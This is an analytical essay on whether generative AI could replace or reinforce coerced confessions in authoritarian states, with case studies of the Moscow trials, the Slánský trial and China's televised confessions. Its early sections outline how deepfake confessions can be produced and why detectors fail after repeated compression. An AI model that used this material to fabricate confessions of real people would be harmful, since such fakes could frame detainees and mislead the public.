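# Generative AI, coerced confessions and authoritarian repression

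## What staged confessions are for, and what generative AI can now produce

A coerced confession is a statement of guilt or remorse, true or not, that the authorities obtain by torture, threats, isolation or promises. Authoritarian governments have put such statements before courts and the public for about a century. In a recent example, Belarus forced down an airliner in May 2021 and arrested the journalist Raman Pratasevich, who was on board. The former Syrian detainee Mansour al-Omari (2022) recounts in *‘Confession’ videos under torture* that Pratasevich soon appeared on state television with bruises on his face and confessed to organising mass unrest in Minsk. Courtroom confessions are often part of a show trial, a public trial that the authorities hold for its effect on an audience, with the verdict fixed in advance. Stalin's Moscow trials of 1936 to 1938 are the standard example.

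Generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images, audio or video, can also be used to fabricate confessions. Synthetic media are images, audio or video that such a system has made or substantially altered. *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, a 2024 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of a picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, which circulated in May 2023 and caused a short dip in the US stock market. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not, and a fabricated confession is a deepfake in which a real person appears to confess. An example would be a video of a jailed lawyer admitting to espionage, which a security service had generated from the lawyer's passport photograph. The lawyer need not have said anything, whereas in a coerced confession the footage is authentic and the person did say the words.

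The political question is whether a government that can generate confessions with AI will coerce fewer people, coerce people more effectively, or continue much as before.

### What a state gets from a confession

The most obvious use of a staged confession is as evidence, since a court can cite the defendant's own words as grounds for a conviction. A confession that describes a conspiracy can persuade the public that a plot existed and that the security services stopped it. Seeing a well-known critic repent frightens people who were thinking of doing what the critic did. A speaker who renounces a cause and names accomplices loses credibility, and former allies begin to suspect one another. The recording also helps justify an execution, whether planned or already carried out. A government can also use a confession to bargain with foreign governments, which may have to offer something to get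 the prisoner back.

Al-Omari describes how much work the Syrian security services put into such recordings under Bashar al-Assad. After mass arrests in a neighbourhood, guards wrote down each detainee's job, relatives and political connections, and investigators used the notes to choose whoever best fitted the crime. That detainee had to confess in convincing detail. Those who performed badly were told "you haven't convinced me" and sent back to be tortured until they improved. One man returned to the cell wet and in tears, but smiling, because the officer had finally believed him. In this one former prisoner's account, violence was partly a way to make detainees rehearse.

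In March 2022 Russian forces held the Ukrainian journalist Victoria Roshchyna for six days and, as a condition of her release, made her record a video saying that they had saved her life. Once free, she disclosed that she had read from a script. According to Al-Omari, such videos give loyal audiences a version of events to repeat and give diplomats something to cite at the United Nations. If so, a recording can be useful to a state even after the state's critics have discredited it, and whether a fake could serve the same purposes is a separate question from whether it looks real.

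### Generating a face is different from recognising one

Discussions of AI and repression often conflate classifying systems with generative ones. A classifying system takes existing data and returns a label or a match. Face recognition software, for example, converts a face on camera into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists it holds for known people, and returns the closest identity. A generative system produces a new image, voice or film from a description or a sample. Police can use face recognition to find a protester in a crowd, but they would need a generative system to fabricate a recording of the protester saying something they never said.

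Generators and classifiers overlap in places. Software that detects deepfakes is a classifier, since it sorts videos into real and fake. One family of generators, the generative adversarial network, also contains a classifier. INTERPOL's *Beyond Illusions* (2024), a background paper for police forces, describes it as a contest in which one network produces images, another classifies images as real or generated, and the first improves by producing images that the second classifies as real.

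### How the fakes are made

A face swap puts one person's face on another person's body. According to INTERPOL, the usual tool is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to its essential features and then rebuilds it. In the classic design, developers train one shared encoder on the faces of two people and a separate decoder for each. The encoder learns to capture what the faces have in common, such as pose, expression and lighting. An operator then runs footage of an actor through the encoder and rebuilds each frame with the target's decoder, so the target appears to make the actor's expressions. The method therefore needs both a filmed performance and images of the target. Early tools needed many images, but some later ones need only a single photograph. Everything outside the face is still the actor's, including the hands, the build and, unless someone replaces it, the voice.

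Voice cloning supplies the missing sound. A speech model learns from recordings how a speaker pronounces words and varies pitch, and how emotion changes the delivery. Given a sample of the target's voice and a script, it produces audio of that voice reading the script. A state that taps telephones or records interrogations already has such samples. In 2024, CSIS estimated that thirty minutes of customised audio in a target's voice cost under $10.

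A fully generated video needs no actor. Most current generators use diffusion. During training, developers add random noise to real footage and teach a network to remove it a little at a time. To make a new clip, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a written description. In the image-to-video version, the operator also supplies a real picture as the first frame, and the model generates what follows. Related products animate a portrait to match a soundtrack. According to its product page, ElevenLabs' *Creatify Aurora 2.0* takes one photo and one audio clip and produces up to 59 seconds of a person talking, blinking and gesturing at 1080p. Combined with voice cloning, these tools can fabricate a confession from a photograph, a voice sample and a script.

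### Price and realism in late 2026

Google released its video model Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash on 5 November 2026. The model makes clips of up to 15 seconds with lip-synced speech and lets users revise them by conversation, as Oberoi (2026) reported in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*. According to TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), a product listing based on Google's own pages, users can also extend a clip in steps to 30 seconds and supply up to six reference images to keep a person looking the same. The listing and ADSLZone's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash ya está disponible para todos* (2026) both give the price at 720p as about $0.07 a second. At that rate, ten minutes of footage would cost about $42, although someone would have to join at least twenty clips and hide the seams.

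Even combining the script, voice and images into a film takes less skill than it used to. DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026), a Chinese trade column, describes an experiment in which the video maker Nate Herk gave OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra one open-ended instruction. The model researched and wrote a script, narrated it in a cloned voice, added a digital presenter and edited the result into a finished film.

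A government can avoid commercial services' rules about whom and what they will depict by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that at least one of these now ranks in the top three for quality. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) timed three slightly older open models on a single data-centre chip. The fastest took about three minutes to make a clip of roughly five seconds, and the slowest took 33 minutes. At the fastest model's speed, ten minutes of film would take one chip about six hours, which is well within the means of any security service.

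That study is also the best available evidence on realism, because it tested the format of a televised confession, with one person speaking to a camera from a podium or in a studio. Its dataset contains 271 real clips and 2,420 matching ones generated with seven recent models. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged a sample over 232 sessions. They identified 52.6% of the generated clips as fake and 76.0% of the real ones as real. They caught only 25.2% of the fakes made with LTX 2.3, an open model that started from a single real frame. They also called 24.0% of real clips fake, so they were in effect unable to tell this model's output from genuine footage. Other generators did worse, and viewers caught about three-quarters of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and Wan 2.6.

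These clips were silent and five seconds long, while a confession usually runs for minutes with sound. In a longer recording there are more chances for visible or audible errors, and the viewers who matter most may be people who know the speaker. Pratasevich's father said that his son's language in the Minsk video was not normal, although the recording was real. Coercion makes people stiff and unlike themselves, so viewers might accept an unnatural delivery in a fabricated confession that would make them doubt a fake campaign speech. For the same reason, a real confession can look fake, as a detained politician's statement did to many viewers in Myanmar in 2021.

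Studies of other material found similar results. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, by Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), reviewers judging generated scenes of war and disaster recognised 68.6% of clips from open models as AI-generated and 52.9% from closed commercial ones, with a low of 40.7% for Seedance 2.0. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 viewers spotted 79% of clips animated from an image but only 43% of those generated from text alone, roughly the reverse of what Shykula and colleagues found. No single detection rate therefore applies to all AI video. The viewers in *Synthetic Realities* also mistook more than a third of the real footage for AI-generated video.

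Foreign audiences may be easier to deceive than domestic ones. In a 2024 CSIS experiment, nearly 1,300 North Americans correctly told real images, audio and video from AI-generated ones 51.2% of the time, and their accuracy fell significantly when the speech was in a language they did not know.

### Why software cannot settle the matter

Detection software often identifies AI-generated video in laboratory conditions. Generators leave faint regularities in the fine detail of a frame, too slight for the eye to see, and many detectors measure these. But video compression discards fine detail. H.264, a widely used video format, breaks each frame into coarse and fine patterns and rounds off the fine ones, which viewers hardly miss. Social media platforms compress a video again when a user uploads it, so a clip that has passed through several accounts has lost most of the traces. Compression also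 adds block-shaped marks to real and fake footage alike.

Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, put 10,000 real and AI-manipulated videos through one to twenty rounds of simulated reposting on platforms such as WhatsApp, TikTok and X, then ran 18 detectors on the results. When they set each detector to wrongly flag only 1% of real videos, none caught more than 15% of the fakes. They also tested WaveRep, the best detector by this measure, after successive rounds. Its AUC, the probability that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, fell from 0.93 before compression to close to 0.5, which amounts to guessing, within five rounds.

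Several other teams have found the same weakness. *SynthForensics* (2026) found that heavy compression lowered the best face-based detectors' scores by 25 to 40 percentage points on one set of videos, but didn't lower the scores of detectors that were already close to guessing. When Liang and colleagues simulated the spread of their crisis clips on social media, specially trained detectors flagged 1.4% of the fakes, down from 46.0%.

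Some evidence is more favorable to detectors. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) presents a detector whose average AUC stayed above 92% after fairly strong H.264 compression. However, that test compressed each video only once, and a detector with a high AUC can still miss many fakes when it is set to make few false accusations. Fresh training data also helps. Shykula and colleagues retrained one detector on the output of a single recent generator, and its AUC rose to at least 93% on three commercial generators that were not in its training data, though it stayed near 70% on a fourth. Detectors may well improve, but so far they have done so mostly on clean copies. Outsiders who examine a confession from a closed country seldom have a clean copy, because the broadcaster keeps the original and everybody else works from a recording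 of the broadcast.

Detectors' false alarms matter as much as their misses. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary phone-camera faults, such as unsteady autofocus and grain in poor light, raised one leading detector's false-alarm rate by 39 percentage points. Footage that a prisoner or guard smuggles out of a jail is likely to have these faults. Even a perfect detector would show only whether a camera recorded the scene, not whether somebody had beaten the speaker beforehand.

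### Substitute, complement or neither

Economists' distinction between substitutes and complements also applies to tools of repression. Synthetic media is a substitute for coercion if it lets a state use less coercion. A security service that can generate a confession might leave the prisoner alone, or never make the arrest. Synthetic media is a complement if it makes coercion more useful, for instance if interrogators show a suspect a fake recording of a friend's betrayal and get a real confession sooner.

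Generative AI may also change little, because states could already film false testimony without it. Al-Omari met a former journalist from the pro-government Syrian channel Addounia who described helping to film a woman who worked with the intelligence services. Reading from a script, she claimed that Assad's opponents had raped her. A colleague later leaked the unedited tape, in which she laughs and blames the script for her stumbles. CSIS judged in 2024 that misleading edits and real footage shown out of context were still effective ways to spread false stories and took little effort, which limited what AI could add. A government that already holds the prisoner and controls the camera and the television channel has little reason to care about saving a few dollars a minute.

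Cheap and convincing fakes therefore show only what a state could do. A fall in arrests, torture or forced recordings where a government had adopted synthetic media would be evidence that fakes were replacing coerced confessions. If the fakes mainly helped interrogators and propagandists get more out of the people they already held, that would suggest they complement coercion. If governments fully able to generate confessions kept extracting them from prisoners, the remaining question would be what a prisoner provides that a generated video does not.

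## The Moscow trials and their Eastern European successors, 1936 to 1952

The Soviet political police, the NKVD, obtained written confessions from the defendants before each of the three Moscow trials opened. Stalin's government then had the defendants confess again aloud in court, in front of foreign journalists and diplomats, though it could have published the written confessions and held the trials in secret.

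The first trial ran from 19 to 24 August 1936. Its 16 defendants included Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, who had once led the country with Stalin. The court sentenced all 16 to death on charges of plotting with the exiled Leon Trotsky to murder Soviet leaders. The second trial, from 23 to 30 January 1937, had 17 defendants, including the former industry official Georgy Pyatakov and the journalist Karl Radek. Thirteen received death sentences and four received prison terms. The third, in March 1938, had 21 defendants and ended in 18 death sentences. The best-known defendant was Nikolai Bukharin, a leading party theorist. Another was Genrikh Yagoda, who had headed the NKVD during the first trial. The supposed conspiracy grew with each trial. In 1936 it was a plan to assassinate Stalin and his colleagues, and by 1938 it also included espionage, industrial sabotage and the break-up of the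 Soviet Union.

### How the NKVD prepared the defendants

Investigators preferred people whose real past gave the charges some support. Valentin Olberg, whom the NKVD arrested in January 1936, had corresponded with Trotsky and had entered the Soviet Union on a purchased Honduran passport. He denied the accusations until an interrogation on 13 February, when he began to say that Trotsky had sent him to help kill Stalin. The NKVD used his statements to arrest others, and Stalin made him a central defendant. The organisers also wanted defendants who were willing to perform in court. Alexander Beloborodov was due to appear in the 1937 trial, but they left him out because he would not make the required confession. Nearly every defendant who reached the dock confessed, partly because the NKVD held back those who would not.

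The NKVD's standard method, which prisoners called the conveyor, was for officers to work in shifts, questioning one person for days without letting them sleep. The extent of additional physical torture is less certain for the first trial than for the third. Historians have found no definitive proof that interrogators tortured Zinoviev and Kamenev, who were defendants in the first. Memoirs claim that the two agreed to confess after the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, promised to spare them, their families and their followers. Bukharin, a defendant in the third trial, held out for three months against interrogators who had an order reading "beating permitted" and who threatened his young wife and infant son.

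Interrogators used each confession to help extract the next. Kamenev gave in on 23 July 1936 and named Zinoviev as a leader of the plot. Three days later interrogators had one of Zinoviev's own followers accuse him to his face, and Zinoviev offered a full confession. At the second trial Radek implicated Bukharin, who became the main defendant at the third. Stalin took part in drafting the confessions. When Bukharin read his confession with Stalin's corrections, he withdrew all of it, and a double team of interrogators started again. Stalin later watched part of the trial from a concealed room.

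In court, the defendants had to repeat their signed confessions in answer to questions from the prosecutor, Andrey Vyshinsky. Bukharin resisted by refusing to go beyond his written statement. He accepted general responsibility but denied knowledge of specific crimes, and remarked that "the confession of the accused is a medieval principle of jurisprudence". His biographers Stephen Cohen and Robert Tucker think he used coded language to condemn Stalinism while keeping his side of a bargain to save his family. The novelist Arthur Koestler and others saw his testimony as a believer's last service to the party.

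### What outsiders could check

Two of the best-known errors in the testimony concerned events abroad, where the NKVD could not control the records. At the first trial, Eduard Holtzman confessed to a conspiratorial visit to Copenhagen in 1932 and named the Hotel Bristol as the meeting place. A week after the trial, a Danish Social Democratic newspaper reported that the hotel had been demolished in 1917. At the second trial, Pyatakov testified that he had flown to Oslo in December 1935 to receive instructions from Trotsky, but no such flight had taken place.

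The Dewey Commission established this about the flight. Trotsky's American supporters had set it up in 1937 under the philosopher John Dewey, and it questioned Trotsky in Mexico that April. Its 422-page report, *Not Guilty*, covered the first two trials and called them frame-ups. The commissioners found the confessions inherently too improbable to be true, whatever means the police had used to get them. One member, Carleton Beals, had resigned during the hearings, complaining that his colleagues adored Trotsky and had cross-examined him for only a day and a half. His complaint is a fair reason to distrust the commission's view of Trotsky's character and politics, but it does not affect the finding about the flight, which did not depend on Trotsky's word.

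Foreign opinion was divided at first and became more sceptical as the charges grew. Many Westerners who attended the trials thought them fair because the defendants confessed in public with no visible sign of torture or drugs. The British lawyer and Labour MP Denis Pritt predicted that people would come to see that the charge was true and the confessions correct. In August 1936 the American magazine *The Nation* found it equally unthinkable that Moscow would hold an open trial without proof and that Trotsky had conspired with the Gestapo. By March 1938 the *New York Times* was comparing the proceedings to an American government executing Jefferson and Madison for plotting to return the country to George III. Communist parties abroad mostly praised the trials throughout.

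The defendants' presence persuaded people, at least for a time, including some who would have dismissed a printed statement. But people did not always need to see a confession to believe the accused were guilty. In June 1937 a military court tried Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and other senior officers in secret, and the authorities shot them the same night. The American ambassador, Joseph Davies, concluded that they must have been guilty of something, since their fellow officers would hardly have accepted the executions otherwise. Many Soviet communists also believed they were guilty. By then two public trials had made treason among senior figures seem plausible, which may be why the authorities could condemn a third group without a public trial.

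### Retraction in court

A defendant who testifies in public can also retract his confession. On the first day of the 1938 trial Nikolai Krestinsky, a former senior official, repudiated his written confession and pleaded not guilty to every charge. Overnight his jailers applied what they called "special measures", which among other things dislocated his left shoulder. He pleaded guilty the next day, but foreign observers had heard his denial and saw him reverse it.

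After the war, Stalin's allies in Eastern Europe held similar trials of their own leading communists. Stalin's break with Yugoslavia in 1948 had made him determined to suppress any other independent line. In Sofia in December 1949, Traicho Kostov, one of the most powerful men in the Bulgarian party, disowned his written confession in open court. The court had it read out anyway and convicted him, and the government executed him that month. The government could put a confession on the record and kill him without his cooperation, but it lost the spectacle of Kostov confessing in public.

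Other governments avoided the risk by waiting. Poland never tried Władysław Gomułka, because he refused to learn his part, according to a 1990 review in The New York Review of Books of historian Karel Kaplan's archive-based book on the later Prague trial. Gomułka was eventually released and outlived the trials.

### The Slánský trial

The Prague trial of November 1952 was the largest of the series, and its preparation is unusually well documented. Kaplan had worked for the official commissions that reopened the case in the 1960s and later smuggled documents to West Germany. The 14 defendants were senior communists, led by Rudolf Slánský, who had been general secretary of the Czechoslovak party until the previous year. The prosecution described 11 of them as "of Jewish origin" and alleged a Zionist, American and British plot. After eight days the court sentenced 11 defendants to death and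 three to life imprisonment.

Slánský was at first the alleged victim in the case. In February 1951, after months of interrogation, regional party secretary Otto Šling confessed to leading a plot to assassinate him. Stalin was dissatisfied with the case, and in November 1951 he sent an envoy to Prague to have Slánský made the chief conspirator. Prisoners who had spent half a year learning the first version then had to learn another. Soviet advisers wrote the indictment, and the Czechoslovak president, Klement Gottwald, revised parts of it himself. Investigators dropped the charge that Slánský had promoted a separate Czechoslovak road to socialism, because Gottwald had been the main promoter of that idea.

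The chief interrogator, Bohumil Doubek, described the methods in a 1955 statement, which Kaplan (2002) published with an introduction in *StB o sobě*. Doubek and a colleague questioned Šling during the day. At night two other officers shouted at him, insulted him and shook him to keep him awake, without really questioning him. Another prisoner, Otto Fischl, nicknamed his two interrogators the day lieutenant and the night lieutenant. When Šling invented a story about motorised strike units for a coup, General Zdeněk Novák confirmed it. Doubek realised that Novák's interrogator must have told him what to say, because the units did not exist.

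Written statements were produced the same way. One interrogator, František Homolka, prepared important statements with a Soviet adviser before going through them with the prisoner. Even when the prisoner agreed to everything, Homolka took the text back for approval before allowing a signature. Doubek admitted that he and another officer had helped a prisoner write a confession to spying for Yugoslavia that neither officer believed. Doubek was under investigation when he wrote this, so he had good reason to shift responsibility onto the Soviet advisers. But he also incriminated himself and his friends, and other records support his general account of who controlled the texts.

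Some prisoners cooperated out of conviction. Marie Švermová, a party official, later said she had come to see her confession as a task to perform in the party's interest. Slánský resisted for months. In January 1952 he locked his interrogator out of the room and tried to hang himself from the window handle with an alarm cord. Officers had to remove the lock to reach him, and a prison doctor revived him, although the police intended to hang him. From then on, officers chained him by the leg to a ring in the wall during questioning.

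### Rehearsals and the spare recording

The advisers chose the final 14 prisoners so that each important part of the state would appear to have a traitor in it. They also considered how reliably the prisoners would follow the script. According to The Spectator (1969), officials then combined the 14 sets of questions and answers, removed the contradictions and had the result translated for the Soviet advisers. The prisoners learned their parts by heart and practised their tone of voice, facial expressions and gestures. Officers tested them twice a day until they were word-perfect.

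The party had reason to worry about how defendants would deliver their testimony. In May 1952 an internal report on other political trials complained that defendants were giving answers the security police had taught them, and that this sounded more like theatre than a court. The rehearsals did not entirely solve the problem. The Slánský defendants spoke in tired, monotonous voices, and a worker sent to watch reported their lack of emotion and wondered why they did not seem afraid for their lives. When a prosecutor lost his place and skipped two questions, the defendant still gave the memorised answers in their original order, so they no longer matched the questions, though apparently few people noticed.

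According to the New York Review account of Kaplan's findings, the organisers also taped the rehearsals and kept the recording ready in a room next to the court. If a defendant departed from the script, as Kostov had done, technicians would switch off the microphone and play the rehearsed answer, and radio listeners would hear nothing unusual. There is no sign that anyone used the recording.

The surviving recordings neither confirm nor rule out this plan. The Czech National Archives' inventory (2020) lists 184 tapes, one of them missing, with about 62 hours of sound, all from the eight days in court. Accounts of the broadcasts also differ. *The Rudolf Slánský Affair* (2017) says the trial could be followed live on Prague radio for a full week, whereas *Film and audio recordings from the trial*, by the Czech National Archives, says the radio continuously broadcast selected parts of the recording.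 A spare tape was the only way to hide a retraction from listeners if the broadcasts were live, but if editors chose the extracts first, they could have left the retraction out. The story therefore rests on Kaplan's research into the party files, a strong source, but the tape itself has not turned up among the court recordings.

If the account is right, the Prague organisers had planned to cover a defendant's lapses with a spare tape, giving listeners a false version of what the defendant was saying at that moment. They still needed the defendant to make the tape, because it was a recording of the defendant's real voice. Interrogators had to break the prisoner first, and the prisoner had to deliver the lines correctly at least once.

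A defendant could keep to the script and still add to it. In his final speech, André Simone, a former newspaper editor, used long passages from Koestler's *Darkness at Noon*, a novel about an innocent Bolshevik who confesses. The French communist newspaper printed the speech, and Koestler recognised his own words and took them as a message that Simone was innocent too.

### What the governments gained

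By the time of the trial the advisers had a complete text, which the government later published as a transcript. The government could have printed it without a trial and with far less effort, but the security police spent more than a year on some of the prisoners, risked a defendant retracting his confession in court as Traicho Kostov had in 1949, and afterwards paid bonuses to 321 of their officers. Historians offer several explanations of why a trial was worth the effort, and these are not fully consistent with one another.

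The public was meant to believe the story. According to Kaplan, one aim of the trials was the "discovery", before the whole world, of an international conspiracy against the Soviet Union. A known communist confessing in his own voice was better evidence of this than an anonymous accusation. By 5 December 1952 the party and the court had received 8,520 resolutions about the case, and many citizens had signed petitions for the death penalty. Refusing to sign was dangerous, so the resolutions and petitions are poor evidence of what people thought. Eleven days after the executions, the education minister was still publicly denying rumours that the police had used torture or drugs.

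A confession could also damage the party it was supposed to protect when people believed it. At party meetings, members asked how Gestapo and imperialist agents could have reached the top of the party, and who was supervising the leaders. Kaplan thought it was only one step from such questions to demanding control from below. Gottwald told members at a party rally to trust the party. Radio Prague International's *Rudolf Slánský* reports a view that the party never really recovered from the news that such a senior figure could have been a traitor.

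A second explanation, which Kaplan also gives, is that the trials were meant to frighten anyone who showed even a hint of departing from Soviet demands. The New York Review essay goes further and argues that violating common sense was the main point, because it proved that the state could have an outrageous lie treated as true. On this view, it hardly mattered that the Hotel Bristol did not exist. People who recognised the lie and still had to applaud it learned how little they could do. A retraction was much more dangerous than a factual mistake because it showed someone refusing in public.

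The third concerns discipline among the rulers' own officials. In Kaplan's account, the trials replaced leaders whom Moscow no longer wanted with obedient ones. The frightened survivors asked for more Soviet advisers, until institutions would not make even minor decisions without them. But a government can remove officials without a public trial, and most of the Soviet purge took place out of public view. The police arrested 98 of the 139 members of the Soviet Central Committee elected in 1934, while the three Moscow trials together had only 54 defendants, many of whom were not committee members.

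The public confessions must therefore have added something to the arrests and executions, and fear and discipline explain it better than belief does. Officials already knew that the state could kill them. When they watched Slánský ask for his own death, they saw that the state could also make a man of his rank agree that he deserved to die. A printed confession could not have shown them this, and neither could Kostov's after he denied it in court.

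## China's televised confessions and proof-of-life videos

Chinese police have largely avoided the risk of a retraction in open court, like those in Moscow and Sofia, by filming detainees before trial, often before any formal arrest. They can discard bad takes, and editors decide what viewers hear. But a prisoner may later leave custody and describe how the police made the recording.

*Scripted and Staged* (2018), by Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group that campaigns against televised confessions, is the most detailed account of the practice. The group searched English and Chinese news reports for confessions televised between July 2013 and February 2018, then located the recordings on the broadcasters' websites. It found 45 broadcasts with 37 main confessors. Almost 50 other detainees appeared in supporting roles, usually to accuse somebody. The state broadcaster CCTV carried more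 than 90% of the broadcasts. Journalists, lawyers, activists and others in what the group calls "rights" cases account for 27 of the 45. The share is probably lower across Chinese television as a whole, because the group looked only for cases that English-language media had covered. It estimated that there were hundreds or thousands of televised confessions in total, including those of petty criminals.

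The group also gathered testimony from 12 people. Most had confessed on television, some had recorded confessions that never aired, one had refused throughout, and one was a prisoner's daughter. The sample is not representative, because people who stood by their confessions were unlikely to volunteer. But three witnesses held by different agencies, in Shanghai, in Ningbo and near Beijing, independently described officers directing the filming, and others gave similar accounts.

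### Costume, script and retakes

Peter Dahlin, a Swede who ran a legal aid organisation in Beijing, spent several weeks in a secret prison in January 2016. He normally wore grey sweatpants and an orange vest there, but before his confession was filmed an agent told him to shower and put on his own clothes, and gave him a sheet of questions and answers to memorise. A CCTV journalist read the questions from out of shot, while agents corrected his posture and pace and rewrote answers between takes. Dahlin refused to call his colleagues criminals, and the agents gave way.

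Dahlin's script included a line saying he had "hurt the feelings of the Chinese people". He was keen to say it because he expected foreign viewers to recognise the stock phrase and conclude that he was speaking under compulsion. He stumbled over it four times and got it right on the fifth. André Simone had slipped Koestler's words into his final speech in Prague for a similar purpose, but the police wrote Dahlin's line.

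Another detainee, whom the study calls Wen, spent about seven hours in a hotel suite recording what became a minute or two of television. Officers told a third detainee to sob. Lam Wing-kee, a Hong Kong bookseller, made about a dozen recordings. For one of them, the police turned a basement into a courtroom, with his interrogator playing the judge and a policewoman in civilian clothes playing a witness. The lawyer Chen Taihe tried to slip in that he "didn't intend" the alleged crime so that he could disown the confession later, but his interrogators made him start again each time.

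Until 2015, detainees in rights cases appeared in jail settings, often in prison vests or handcuffs. After that, police came to prefer filming them in civilian clothes in a hotel room or office, perhaps to hide the coercion from foreign viewers. These settings did not reflect the conditions in which detainees were held. Eighteen of the 45 confessions came from people in "residential surveillance at a designated location", a form of detention that allows up to six months of solitary confinement without visits from family or a lawyer.

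A determined prisoner could still stop the filming. On 1 August 2015 officers put a hood over the lawyer Wang Yu and drove her to the CCTV building, where she hid her face behind her hair and refused to speak until they took her away. In October interrogators showed her a police photograph of her 16-year-old son, whom officers had caught trying to leave the country, and she fainted. She then recited a statement they had written, after they assured her that it was only for a police chief. After her release she discovered that CCTV had broadcast it. Interrogators had told several of the other witnesses the same lie. By the time of a later recording, her treatment in custody had damaged her memory so badly that the police put her lines on a computer screen in large type, but they still did not get a version they were willing to air.

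### Confessions that answer critics

In 14 of the 45 broadcasts, detainees disputed criticism of the authorities. The Swedish publisher Gui Minhai disappeared from his holiday home in Thailand in October 2015. In January 2016 he said on CCTV that he had returned to China voluntarily and wanted no help from Sweden. The lawyer Xie Yang gave his own lawyers a detailed account of being beaten, shackled and kept awake, but in May 2017 he denied on television that anyone had tortured him. He had given his lawyers a handwritten note in advance saying that any confession he made would be coerced.

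Securing a conviction seems to have mattered less. The journalist Chen Yongzhou confessed on air to taking several payments, including one of 500,000 yuan, but prosecutors later accused him of accepting 30,000 yuan in total. At least five of the 37 main confessors stood trial for offences other than those they had admitted on television, and the police freed at least eight without charge. Safeguard Defenders concluded that the accusations were fabricated. The figures do not prove this, since police elsewhere also change or drop charges, but a government that mainly wanted evidence for court would have had little reason to broadcast confessions it never used.

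### Peter Humphrey's confession and the British regulator

Peter Humphrey, a British former journalist, ran a corporate investigations firm in Shanghai with his American wife, Yu Yingzeng. Police detained them both in the summer of 2013. On 24 August, two interrogators asked Humphrey to "meet the media" and suggested that cooperation would bring leniency. By his account, he agreed in writing to see a few print reporters and ruled out any filming.

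On the Monday morning a doctor gave him a sedative that he normally received only in the evening. Guards brought him a new prison vest and took him past a crowd of cameras to a large interrogation room, where they locked him, in handcuffs, into a chair inside a steel cage. His chief interrogator read questions from a script while camera crews pushed their lenses between the bars.

CCTV News, the English-language channel that became CGTN at the end of 2016, broadcast about eight seconds of Humphrey speaking on 27 August. He appeared to say in Mandarin that he had obtained personal information illegally, and he apologised to the Chinese government. Humphrey insists that he said only that he was sorry *if* he had broken the law, and that editors cut the condition. The channel's second interview with him, from July 2014, gives this some support, because in it he says in English that "if we have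 broken Chinese law then I feel very ashamed".

A Shanghai court sentenced him to two and a half years in August 2014. The authorities released him early on medical grounds in June 2015, and he returned to Britain, where he publicly disowned both confessions. In November 2018 he complained to Ofcom, the UK broadcasting regulator, which had jurisdiction because the channel held a British licence.

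The licence holder, Star China Media, replied that its journalist had seen no sign of distress, that reporters had asked the questions and that the police had provided no script. It also produced a note, apparently signed by Humphrey, agreeing to meet Chinese journalists. The note does not contain the ban on filming that he remembers writing.

On 6 July 2020, the regulator Ofcom upheld Peter Humphrey's complaint without deciding whether anyone had mistreated him (*Complaint by Mr Peter Humphrey about China 24 and News Hour*, 2020). It reasoned that a man who confesses before his trial, in front of the people holding him, may not be speaking freely, however calm he looks. According to a note from 2014, the police had also promised him a "favourable and lenient" outcome. The broadcaster therefore had grounds for doubt when it presented his words as voluntary. Because the finding rested on the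 circumstances of the filming, a more natural performance would not have changed it.

Ofcom's *Notice of Sanction* (2021) imposed the penalty on 8 March 2021, a £100,000 fine for unfair treatment and invasion of privacy. Ofcom's *Decisions* (2021), published on 27 August, added two more £100,000 fines. One was for two broadcasts about Gui Minhai, whose daughter Angela had complained on his behalf. According to Ofcom's *Sanction*, the channel used footage shot by the police in the first broadcast and did not tell viewers that he was in a detention centre. The other fine was for a November 2019 programme about Simon Cheng, a former employee of the British consulate in Hong Kong. Cheng had told the BBC that Chinese police tortured him, and CGTN responded with footage in which he appeared to admit breaking the law.

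CGTN had already lost its licence before the first fine, for other reasons. Ofcom (2021) revoked it on 4 February because Star China Media had no editorial control over the channel, and because the Chinese Communist Party ultimately controlled the company due to take over the licence. The trade magazine Broadcast and CableSat's *International Circuit* reported that the channel later returned to British screens under a French licence.

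Safeguard Defenders credits the British investigation with almost ending such broadcasts on CGTN. The regulator may have had some effect, but it cannot explain the earlier decline across Chinese television. The group counted between 9 and 14 high-profile confessions a year in 2013–2016 but two in 2017, a year before Humphrey complained. Over the same period, courts seem to have released more videos of defendants confessing at trial, which the count excludes, so some confessions may have moved from television to these videos.

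### What happens when the speaker gets out

Five of the 37 main confessors had publicly retracted their confessions by early 2018. Humphrey, Dahlin and Lam did so in person once they were outside mainland China. The journalist Gao Yu retracted hers through her lawyer, and the village leader Lin Zuluan retracted his through his family. Most witnesses who still lived in China spoke only under pseudonyms. Someone forced to confess can therefore expose the coercion later, but usually only if the state lets them go or fails to silence everyone around them.

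The police can also use the recordings to answer a retraction. In June 2016 Lam, who was on bail, stayed in Hong Kong and told a press conference that his televised confession had been scripted. Three weeks later CCTV broadcast older footage of him confessing. CGTN responded to Cheng in the same way. According to VOA's *“令人羞耻” 央视前外籍专家曝内幕* (2026), an editor who handled that story called it the worst script they had ever edited. The editor first saw it half an hour before broadcast and thought managers had rushed it because they knew it was wrong. VOA says the former staff it describes were employed in 2022 and 2023, which does not fit a programme from 2019, so the account needs some caution.

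Even a convincing retraction may not restore a person's standing, since proving that the police wrote the script does not show what else the prisoner told them. Some of Wen's fellow activists thought he had betrayed his friends. The journalist Zhao Sile sympathised with people in his position but said she would find it hard to work with them again, because they might give her name under interrogation.

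### The Uyghur videos

A proof-of-life video shows a detained or missing person saying that they are alive and well. Kidnappers use such videos in negotiations. Chinese state media began publishing them after the government started the mass internment of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of the Xinjiang region, in 2017. Many researchers estimate that a million or more people were detained. Uyghurs abroad lost contact with their families and started to campaign for news of them.

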